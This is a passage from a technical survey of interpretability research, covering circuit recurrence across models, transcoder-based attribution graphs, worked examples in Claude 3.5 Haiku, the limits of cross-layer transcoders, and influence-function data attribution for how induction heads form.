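If a description repairs 80% of the damage where it applies and 10% elsewhere, its score is 0.8, the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1. A weight passed if its average score on new text was reliably about 0.75 or higher and its description covered no more than half of all positions.

| Model | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|
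| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on short stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 0.4% |

The comparison between the two story models is the fairest because they have the same architecture and training text, and it clearly favours sparsity. But even in the best model, about 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable short description. A description of when a weight matters also doesn't explain what it does.

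Sparsity doesn't always help. In one set of experiments with image models, sparse versions had circuits with about 2.5 times fewer connections but at least as many active nodes, and their neurons were no easier to interpret. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many MLP neurons can be active instead of how many weights are nonzero. It also reports neurons that mostly have single meanings, and finds that moderately wider layers can make up for the loss in performance. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes keeping weight-sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge.

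### Do the same circuits recur?

Wang and colleagues also looked briefly at GPT-2 Medium, the next larger model. As in GPT-2 Small, only a few heads directly affected the choice of name. But some of them didn't attend to either name, so the larger model's method seems more complicated.

Tigges and colleagues found more consistency in a broader study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), which followed circuits for several simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The same kinds of component appeared at similar points in training. Heads sometimes lost a role and others took it over, but the algorithm stayed the same.

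Related tasks can also share heads within a model. In 2023, Merullo and colleagues compared the name task with one in which GPT-2 Medium had to give the colour of an object from a list. About 78% of the heads in the two circuits were the same.

It is less certain that circuits are shared when the concept is broader. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how four models distinguish people from things. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" should be followed by something like a storm. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit in each model that recovered at least 85% of the model's preference for the appropriate kind of word. The circuit used 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and 7% to 13% in the other three models.

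The circuits had a similar overall structure. Information about the verb was available early and passed through the first MLP layer. Later MLP layers had the most direct effect on the answer, while attention heads mostly moved information between positions. Ablating just the 20 highest-ranked connections removed over 90% of the preference in every model, and a new search without the original circuit found no strong backup circuit.

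Punzo and colleagues then tested each circuit on new sentences, on proper names in place of common nouns, and on both changes together. The next table gives each circuit's accuracy. The full models scored between 84% and 94% on the last test.

| Model | New sentences | Proper names | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 95% | 69% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% | 83% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% | 89% | 17% |
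| Qwen 3 4B | 33% | 79% | 52% |

The circuits often kept working under one change but not both, even though the models could still do the task. Each circuit therefore captures part of how its model handles the distinction. The researchers also searched for circuits using only sentence pairs that the model got right, about half of the total, so the circuits don't explain the failures.

Whether two models appear to share a circuit can also depend on how researchers compare them. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs. The overlap between a dense model and one with 75% of its weights set to zero was low, and sometimes close to chance, when they compared connections, but much higher when they compared the ten most important attention heads.

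Most of that agreement among heads came from how the software broke ties. If 20 heads have equal scores and the software always picks the ten lowest-numbered ones, it will pick the same ten in both models, whatever the heads do. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

Their proofs also show how a model can reuse a circuit for part of a harder task. Some proofs needed only one rule, such as joining two known statements with "and". Others combined rules, for example by using the joined statement to prove an "or" statement. The circuits for combined proofs included components that weren't in the circuits for the separate rules. Ablating these extra components in a sparse model made the model worse at combined proofs, but it could still do most of the simple ones.

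## How do attribution graphs trace features through a large model?

An attribution graph shows which features were active while a model processed a single prompt and how much each contributed to later features. Researchers then test the most important connections by intervening in the model. To find the name-choosing circuit in GPT-2 Small, by contrast, researchers needed sets of matched sentences and a separate patching experiment for each step.

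### Transcoders

Sparse autoencoder features are awkward for tracing because they describe a layer's activations, not how the layer computed them. To follow one feature to another through an MLP layer, a researcher has to go through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. A transcoder instead learns to do the MLP layer's job. It takes the layer's input x and predicts the layer's output y, using only a few active features:

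f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

ŷ = W_d f + b_d

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

Each transcoder feature reads one direction before the layer and writes one direction after it, with a single nonlinear step in between. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda) used this property to trace circuits from feature to feature.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to a cross-layer transcoder. A feature in this version still reads the residual stream at one layer, but it helps predict the MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

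f_l = JumpReLU(E_l x_l)

ŷ_l = D₁→ₗ f₁ + D₂→ₗ f₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ f_l

E_l contains the directions that the features at layer l read, and Dₖ→ₗ contains the directions that features from layer k write at layer l. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. All the layers train together, with the loss

Σ_l ‖y_l − ŷ_l‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · fᵢ)

where dᵢ is a single long vector made by joining everything that feature i writes, and c is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths.

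Writing to many layers is meant to avoid repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced this chain with features in layer 1. Paths from the prompt to the output averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer version and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders.

### Replacing part of the model

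Ameisen and colleagues swap every MLP layer for the transcoder's prediction and call the result a replacement model. They first tried this on an 18-layer research model, using a transcoder with 10 million features. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time, in a test that excluded easy cases by using only tokens the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. For the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, they trained a transcoder with 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on each token. Its normalised error was about 22%, compared with 11.5% for the research model.

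A stand-in whose predictions differ from the original's on half of these tokens can't reliably explain the original, so the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add a constant equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. They also freeze the attention patterns and the layer normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. The resulting local replacement model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match however bad the transcoder is, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

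### Why the edges are linear

Three parts of a transformer normally stop one feature's effect on another from being a simple multiple of its activation. They are the neurons' nonlinear functions, the softmax that computes attention weights, and the divisor in layer normalisation. Transcoder features replace the neurons, and the other two are now constants. Between one feature's output and the next feature's input, only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers remain, so

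edge from s to t = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of the source feature and w adds up every direct route from s to t, through the residual stream and through attention heads.

Suppose s is at an earlier position than t, has an activation of 2, and writes (1, 0). An attention head turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), multiplies it by a frozen weight of 0.9, and adds the result to the stream at t's position. The frozen divisor there is 1.5, and t reads the direction (0, 3). Then w = 0.9 × 3 ÷ 1.5 = 1.8, and the edge from s to t is 2 × 1.8 = 3.6. If t also receives edges of 1 and −0.6, its total input is 3.6 + 1 − 0.6 = 4.

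Doubling s's activation in this model would double its edge to 7.2. In the original model, doubling it might also change the divisor or where the head attends, and the graph leaves out both effects. The feature's own threshold remains nonlinear, so the edges account exactly for its input but don't show what would happen if that input fell below the threshold.

An attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error corrections and the likely outputs. The error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nobody knows what produced them. One backward pass computes all the edges into a node.

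### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges into each node and divide them by their total, so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence is the sum over all its paths to the output. If A is the matrix of these shares, the total over paths of every length is

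B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose an output gets 60% of its input from one feature and 40% from an error node. The feature gets 75% of its own input from a token in the prompt and 25% from another error node. The token's influence on the output is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The error nodes account for the remaining 0.55, although the feature looks well explained on its own.

The researchers report the same division for real graphs. The 18-layer model continues "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". In its graph, 61% of the influence on that answer came from the prompt's tokens and 39% from error nodes. With ordinary transcoders, only 37% came from the tokens.

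By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence, then most of the edges between them. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes, while a setting that prunes less left 236.

People then group features with similar roles into "supernodes". For example, three features might respond to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts, but when the model is forming an acronym, all three matter only because the word starts with D. Grouping is laborious and subjective, but it compensates for features that are too narrow. When Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all of them.

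### Testing a connection

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it provides hypotheses about the original model. To test them, the researchers change the activations of a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. They hold the MLP outputs at their altered values up to a chosen layer, then let the later layers respond, keeping attention patterns frozen throughout.

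Some of these tests are almost certain to succeed. If the graph shows A exciting B, inhibiting A should lower B, because the same fixed weights determine both the edge and the effect. Effects further downstream are more informative. If B excites C, and C raises a word's logit, only inhibiting A in the original model can show whether C and the logit also fall. In the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect on the output, which makes success more likely.

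### From Dallas to Austin

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The paper examines whether the model works out the state first or has memorised a link between the two cities.

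In the graph, features for "Dallas" excite features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" excite a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both excite "say Austin", which raises the logit of "Austin". Both groups also raise that logit directly. Direct edges also run from the Dallas features to the "say Austin" features, bypassing the two-step route through Texas.

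This example uses made-up numbers to show how an inhibition test works on this graph. Suppose "say Austin" receives 3 from Texas, 2 from "say a capital", 0.5 from Dallas and 0.5 from an error node, for a total of 6. Setting the Texas features to zero lowers the total to 3, so "say Austin" stays active. Multiplying their original values by −1 instead brings the total to 0. The researchers often had to use negative multiples like this to change the output, probably because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

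Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals instead. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but not Texas. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give an answer that wasn't a capital. These results fit two separate routes, one through Texas and one through "say a capital", that meet at "say Austin".

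Lindsey and colleagues got more specific evidence by swapping features. They collected the features for California from a matching prompt about Oakland. On the Dallas prompt, they then inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Damaging the model would be very unlikely to produce the capital of the substituted state by itself. The model can therefore use an intermediate representation of the state on this prompt, even if the shortcut also contributes. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, but some required stronger activation.

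### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, which writes one word at a time, represented possible rhymes for the second line of a couplet before it began writing that line. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". On the line break between the two, features for the rhyming sound had already activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

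To test whether these features mattered, the researchers inhibited both and activated a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. The "rabbit" features also influenced the words in between by exciting features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers inhibited the "rabbit" features, the model chose a transition better suited to "habit".

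The group then activated "rabbit" or "green" at the corresponding point in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time, often rewriting the whole line to reach it. This is good evidence that such features can guide a line, but not that the model always plans this way. The group found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. In the rest, the transcoder may have missed them, or the model may not have planned.

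### Two routes to a sum

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the same model's graph shows two routes, one rough and one exact. The rough route combines features for numbers near 36 and near 60 into a feature for sums near 92. The exact route uses only the last digits. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates one for sums that end in 5. Together the routes give 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

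The intermediate feature for a pair of digits exists for a mathematical reason. When two inputs reach a feature through separate edges, their contributions simply add up, so for a feature's total input p,

p(1 + 4) + p(2 + 3) = p(1 + 3) + p(2 + 4)

If the feature is active for both sums on the left, it must also be active for at least one on the right. So a single feature can't detect every pair that adds up to 5 without also responding to a sum of 4 or 6. The model first needs features for particular pairs. Ameisen and colleagues call these lookup table features, and a later feature can combine them.

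When the researchers inhibited the feature for a first number ending in 6, the exact route weakened but the rough one stayed largely intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. This pattern doesn't always hold, since inhibiting the feature for 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 expected from 6 + 6. These results support the separation between the two routes better than they support any rule for predicting the wrong digit.

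The same lookup feature was active when the model predicted the year in an academic citation for volume 36 of a journal whose numbering started from 1959. Replacing this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This test is more informative than the one on bare sums because it shows that the feature has the same function in text with no plus sign.

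Nikankin and colleagues had described arithmetic in language models as a collection of crude rules. The graph also shows how the rules connect. It differs from Claude 3.5 Haiku's own explanation. When asked how it got 95, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

Addition was unusually easy to study because the researchers could plot every feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Before that, they had judged the lookup feature only from examples of text, as they must for most features, and had mistaken it for one that detects sums ending in 5.

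### When the model recognises a name

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name is unknown, and the model replied that it couldn't find a record of him. In the attribution graph, this reply traces back to "can't answer" features, which are active by default because the chat format excites them. Features for unfamiliar names excite them further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model outputs "basketball".

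When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Inhibiting those features on the Jordan question sometimes made the model respond with words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question did not produce the refusal expected from the proposed circuit. Many of the successful interventions also needed activations far above their natural levels. The circuit probably explains only part of how the model decides whether to answer.

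Attribution graphs can suggest how a false answer arises. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The model apparently knew his name but not his papers. Some known-name features were weakly active and inhibited the "can't answer" group of features. Strongly inhibiting the known-name features eventually led the model to refuse to answer.

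Ordinary graphs wouldn't reveal this mechanism, because they show only active features and the mechanism depends on a feature staying off. The researchers found it by comparing prompts with known and unknown names. They would have struggled to find it without already suspecting which features to compare.

### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even those graphs cover only a small part of what the model computed.

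Frozen attention is one reason for the failures. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed the model copying "B" from the correct option but not how it had recognised that option. A later method, query-key attribution, addresses this gap. Error nodes caused a different failure when a user wrote a request for malware in scrambled letters. Nearly all the important nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led the model to refuse.

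Ameisen and colleagues also tested the connections more systematically in the 18-layer model. They ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs estimated. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which interventions will matter. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the local replacement model pointed in similar directions to those in the original model, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but its predictions became much less accurate over later layers.

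### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

A feature that can write to every later layer might also bypass a step that the original model really takes. Researchers who had used both kinds of transcoder noticed that the two sometimes gave very different accounts of the same prompt, and built a small network to find out why. Its four inputs, a, b, c and d, are each 1 or −1. It computes whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

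e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

One of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and both are 0 otherwise. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

which is 1 only if both pairs differ. The network has to compute the four intermediate values before it can compute i.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure for sparsity, none of its second-layer features was ever active. Its first-layer features had learned a lookup table of input combinations and wrote the final answer directly. A graph based on this transcoder would show no path from the intermediate values to the answer, although the original network can no longer compute the answer when that path is cut. Ordinary transcoders trained on the same network kept both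 steps of the computation.

The loss is lower for the shortcut, and no term in it favours keeping the intermediate step. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 at each of two layers has a combined length of √2, or about 1.41, while two separate features that each write one such vector have a total length of 2. The single feature therefore has a lower penalty when activations are equal and the tanh has not levelled off.

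The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers in all layers. The two kinds also gave different accounts of how Gemma 2 2B completes a passage of the MIT software licence with "sell". The ordinary transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs, which were active in 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and in none of 20 controls. Inhibiting these features changed "sell" to "selling". The researchers could find no counterpart to them in the cross-layer transcoder, whose graph looked like pure memorisation. They acknowledged that without knowing the true circuit, they couldn't rule out the cross-layer account.

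One reader replied that a single layer could compute the toy function correctly, and that in the licence case the transcoder might simply have missed a feature. The researchers answered that this was their concern, because the loss encourages transcoders to miss such features. Another reader thought an unfaithful circuit mattered only if it led to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than 1 and −1. The researchers liked the test but pointed out that two methods of multiplication can agree on every input and still be different. A third reader had tried a version of the most promising remedy, penalising what a feature writes at each layer separately. On Qwen 3, it made little difference to how active features were distributed across layers.

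The toy case shows that a transcoder can skip steps, but not how common this is, because a table of 16 inputs is far easier to learn than a table of everything a language model might read. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their Copenhagen example. With ordinary transcoders, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other in turn, but the cross-layer graph did not show this. For the Dallas prompt, the objection casts more doubt on the shortcut than on the Texas step, because the swap test supports the Texas step independently of the graph. A direct edge from Dallas to Austin could be a real shortcut or a Texas step that the transcoder skipped.

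### Replications on open models

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested cross-layer transcoders on a task in GPT-2 Small that Hanna and colleagues had already traced to individual neurons. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Hanna and colleagues had found neurons that promoted later years and suppressed earlier ones, whatever the starting year.

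Goodfire trained about 590,000 features, and its replacement model predicted the same next token as the original 59% of the time. The most influential features promoted larger numbers, but several responded much less to the starting year than the neurons had. One favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, and another contributed only when the starting year was 11. The graph also included a feature that promoted even years after odd ones and was active just before the second of two opposites, as in "pros and cons".

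The replication therefore found relevant features but not the neat mechanism from the earlier study. Goodfire selected its features from a single prompt, while Hanna and colleagues averaged over many, which might partly explain why Goodfire's results were messier. But narrow features that each handle a few starting years are also what we would expect if the transcoder had learned a lookup table.

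The Dallas result transferred more cleanly to an open model, as Lin (2025) demonstrated through Neuronpedia's website in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. Inhibiting the "capital" step changed the answer from "Austin" to "Texas", while inhibiting the Texas step gave "Albany", the capital of New York. Adding a California feature produced "Sacramento". This is one demonstration on a prompt that researchers already knew worked, so it is weak evidence of how often the method succeeds on open models.

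### Features that form a curve

Some quantities are hard to describe one feature at a time. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied such a case in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025). When text has a fixed line width, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to predict where each line will break. It receives tokens, not a picture of the page, so it needs to count the characters in the current line and compare the total with the width of earlier lines.

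The researchers found a family of features that each responded to a range of character counts, with neighbouring ranges overlapping. The model's representations of successive counts lay along a curve in a few dimensions, and the features divided this curve into segments.

The curve explains how attention heads can compare two counts. In a simplified version with a circle, let each character correspond to 2 degrees. A head turns the point for the current count by another 10 degrees, or five characters, and compares it with the point for the line width. Its score is then

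cos(2° × (width − count − 5))

With a width of 80, the score is 1 when the count is 75 and about 0.34 when it is 40, so the head responds most when five characters remain. Heads with different rotations respond at different distances from the edge, and the model combines their outputs into a more precise estimate. The model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word along roughly perpendicular directions, so a linear boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

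Intervening on the curved representations changed the model's predictions of line breaks, and inserting certain characters, such as "@@", could disrupt the count. A graph of single features could show the same computation only as many separate connections. Ten features for the count and ten for the width would have 100 possible pairs, all of which follow from one rotation. The curve is the simpler explanation, but researchers had to recognise it themselves, because neither the transcoder's loss nor the pruning step detects shapes.

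### Tools and extensions

Training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of computation, but researchers can reuse it for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on a single H100, a high-end AI processor, and that one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take over 3,800 hours.

Most users can avoid this cost by using shared tools. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, including Lindsey and Ameisen, published replications and extensions in August 2025. According to Lin, four teams divided the work of training and comparing 11 transcoder designs. The release included cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B and an updated version of circuit-tracer, an open-source program for making the graphs. Neuronpedia generates graphs on request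 and also accepts graphs made with other methods. At the time of the release, its graphs for Qwen3 4B covered at most 64 tokens, far too few for a long chain of written reasoning.

Training a transcoder may not always be necessary. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder gave much better results than neurons with their weak activations set to zero, but they expected graphs made from neurons to be useful too. Arora and colleagues later found that neurons can be just as sparse, which strengthens the case for trying neurons first.

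The main extension of 2026 addresses the frozen attention patterns. The research group OpenMOSS combines transcoders with Lorsa, which replaces the attention layers, and calls the result a Complete Replacement Model. Neuronpedia has redone the Dallas graph with it. This replacement adds a second source of reconstruction error, so a more complete graph isn't necessarily more accurate.

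## Which training data cause a node to form?

To explain why a head or feature exists, researchers have to study how training examples changed the model's weights. Attribution graphs can't explain why it exists because they treat the weights as fixed, and neither can a list of top-activating examples. Retraining the model without each example in turn would take far too long, so researchers first estimate which examples matter.

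### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Koh and Liang brought this old statistical technique to neural networks in 2017.

Let θ be the model's weights, R(θ) the average loss over N training examples, and L(z, θ) the loss on one example z. Suppose training has found the θ that minimises R. If we add εL(z, θ) to the average loss, the minimum moves to new weights, θ′, where the total gradient is again zero:

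∇R(θ′) + ε∇L(z, θ′) = 0

For a small ε, ∇R(θ′) is approximately H(θ′ − θ), where H is the Hessian of the average loss. Solving for the change in the weights gives

θ′ − θ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

The effect on any quantity f that depends smoothly on the weights follows from the chain rule:

influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

Usually f is the loss on a test example. Removing z from the training set corresponds to an ε of −1/N.

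Suppose a model has one weight, θ, predicts θ for every example, and has the loss ½(θ − z)², where z is the correct number. Training it on 1, 2 and 6 sets θ to their average, 3. The gradient for the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3 and H is 1, so the example's influence on θ is 3. Removing it means setting ε to −1/3, so the estimate is that θ will fall by 1, to 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5. The estimate is poor because removing one example in three is a large change. With 1,000 examples, the estimated change in θ would be only 0.1% too small.

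The inverse Hessian makes the weights move further in directions where the average loss is flatter. If the loss on z has a gradient of 2 for each of two weights that don't interact, and the average loss has a curvature of 4 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, the first weight moves by −0.5ε and the second by −4ε.

Computing the inverse exactly is impossible for a language model. With 160 million weights, the Hessian has about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ entries. Even the query and key matrices of a single head in Pythia-160M contain about 98,000 weights, which gives a Hessian of 9.7 billion entries. The usual approximation, EK-FAC, assumes that the inputs to a weight matrix are independent of the gradients at its outputs. The Hessian then splits into two much smaller matrices:

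H ≈ A ⊗ S

A measures how the inputs vary together, and S does the same for the output gradients. Inverting A and S separately gives the inverse of the whole matrix. For the head in Pythia-160M, A and S together have about 606,000 entries. The independence assumption is often wrong, so EK-FAC then uses the gradients of individual examples to re-estimate the curvature in each direction.

### Doubts about the estimates

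The derivation of influence functions assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Large networks rarely meet either condition. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports fairly accurate estimates for shallow image networks but frequent errors for deep, wide ones such as ResNet-50. Accuracy also depended on weight decay and the choice of test example.

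Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, re-examined such experiments and the procedures used to validate the estimates. Validation is difficult because retraining a deep network can lead to a different minimum, even if the data have hardly changed. A mismatch between the estimate and the retrained network may therefore have little to do with the missing example.

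Evidence from language models is mixed. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters and got results competitive with methods that need much more computation to estimate the same quantity. This supports EK-FAC's approximation of the inverse Hessian, but doesn't show whether the quantity predicts the effect of retraining. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. They attributed this partly to approximation errors and uncertain convergence during fine-tuning. But a better approximation wouldn't solve the more basic problem they identified, that a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

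### From the whole model to one head

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan apply this formula to a single unit. They replace the test loss with a probe, p, which measures how well the unit does its job, and include only the unit's weights, θᵤ, in both gradients and in the Hessian, Hᵤ:

influence of z on the unit = −∇p · Hᵤ⁻¹∇L(z)

A positive score means that giving z more weight in training should improve the unit.

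The probe for an induction head uses random tokens repeated in blocks. At each position where the current token has appeared before, it measures how much the head's output directly adds to the logit of the token that followed it earlier. For a previous-token head, the probe is the average attention to the preceding position. In that case, θᵤ contains only the query and key matrices.

The researchers also tried the method on sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M. The highest-scoring text for one feature was full of LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematics, and for another it was full of line breaks. They didn't test these results by retraining, so the texts could activate the features without having caused them to form. The weights they propose for this case belong to the autoencoder, not the model, so a high score may reflect how the autoencoder formed more than how the model did.

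### Retraining with and without the influential examples

Chen, Luo and Pan tested their rankings on induction and previous-token heads in four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. Scoring the whole training set would have taken too much computation, so they scored every example the model saw while each head was forming. For the induction head in the 14-million-parameter model, this was about 1 million examples, from steps 1,000 to 1,999 of Pythia's 143,000.

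They then retrained the models, in most runs changing roughly 10% or less of the examples in that period. In one version, they deleted the highest-scoring examples by ignoring their gradients. In another, they inserted extra copies of those examples shortly before the head would normally form. Deletion delayed or weakened the heads, and duplication made them form sooner. Doing the same to an equal number of random examples had little effect.

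Retraining gives much stronger evidence than the scores alone because it tests the ranking directly. The formula's assumptions are especially doubtful here, since a model less than 2% of the way through training is nowhere near a minimum. But a ranking can be useful even if its derivation doesn't strictly apply.

The top examples for induction heads were highly repetitive. They included LaTeX, code, database rows and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". One was an XML file of colour settings that repeated long blocks of encoded data with small changes. Such text plausibly helps induction heads form, because a head that copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token can predict much of it.

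Simple repetition doesn't explain the whole effect. The researchers also inserted a control set that matched the chosen examples in repeated pairs and triples of tokens, type of text, and entropy (a measure of unpredictability), but the chosen examples worked better. Examples chosen with the full probe also worked better than examples chosen only for their effect on where the head attends, which suggests that the examples help the head learn to copy as well as to find the right position.

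Examples chosen for one induction head also affected the others. In the smallest model, the top examples for three induction heads overlapped heavily with each other, but much less with those for three other heads. The method therefore seems to identify data that favour induction in general, and is less useful for explaining why a particular head became an induction head.

To find out whether the pattern mattered more than the particular documents, the researchers had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, extract about 900 templates from 2,000 top examples and write programs to generate new text from them. Adding this text raised the induction score, the average attention a head gives to the correct earlier position, in all four models:

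| Pythia model | Usual training | With generated text |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31M | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70M | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160M | 0.508 | 0.558 |

The templates all came from the smallest model. Templates from the 160-million-parameter model's own top examples raised that model's score only to 0.521. These scores come from the end of the period studied, so they show that the head formed faster, not necessarily that it was stronger at the end of training.

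### What happened to in-context learning

In the same experiments, in-context learning improved when the induction heads formed faster and got worse when they formed more slowly. The researchers measured in-context learning on Wikipedia text, using much the same method as Olsson and colleagues. They present the result as causal evidence for that group's hypothesis that induction heads underlie in-context learning.

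The experiment shows that the data affected both induction heads and in-context learning. It is less clear that the data affected in-context learning through the heads, because training on an inserted example changes every weight in the model. Repetitive text could also train other components that use earlier tokens, and Chen, Luo and Pan acknowledge that such confounders are possible. A cleaner test would add the same text while preventing induction heads from forming.

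*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ablates the strongest induction head in small trained models. On a synthetic copying task, this did significantly more damage than ablating random heads in OPT-125M and two Pythia models, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Ablating the MLP layer at the same depth did comparable or greater damage. Induction heads are therefore not the only important component, even on a task very close to the one that defines them.

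### Did these examples cause the head?

The most influential 10% of training examples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence, so the other 90% together contributed at least as much. Where the share was half, an example in the top 10% had on average nine times as much positive influence as one of the others.

In Chen, Luo and Pan's experiments, the top examples affected when a head formed, but no single set of them determined whether it would. The heads eventually reached similar scores whether the researchers deleted or duplicated these examples. Induction scores also rose noticeably when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the examples in the period. Chen, Luo and Pan describe the top examples as necessary for the head's development, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

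Influential examples occurred at a steady rate throughout the period, so an unusual batch of data did not set off the sudden rise in the scores either. When the researchers replaced the influential examples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential ones from earlier or later, the effect was much the same. They conclude that the head develops as useful examples accumulate, and that high-scoring examples contribute more than others.

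Repetitive text may still be necessary for the head to form. A random 5% of the data contains about the same proportion of LaTeX and XML as the full set, so this test changes the amount of data but not the kind. Deleting the top 10% does change the mixture, but leaves plenty of ordinary repetition, such as names that recur in a story. The head would therefore almost certainly have formed without any one particular file, but text with repeated sequences may well have caused it.

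*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a failed attempt to keep induction heads from developing. Whenever a head's induction score passed a threshold, the researchers reset its weights to random values. The model then formed more induction heads than it would have without the resets. In another version, they penalised the usual attention pattern during training. With some settings, the model still learned to repeat random sequences by attending one position away. The model kept learning ways to copy as long as copying helped it predict the training data.

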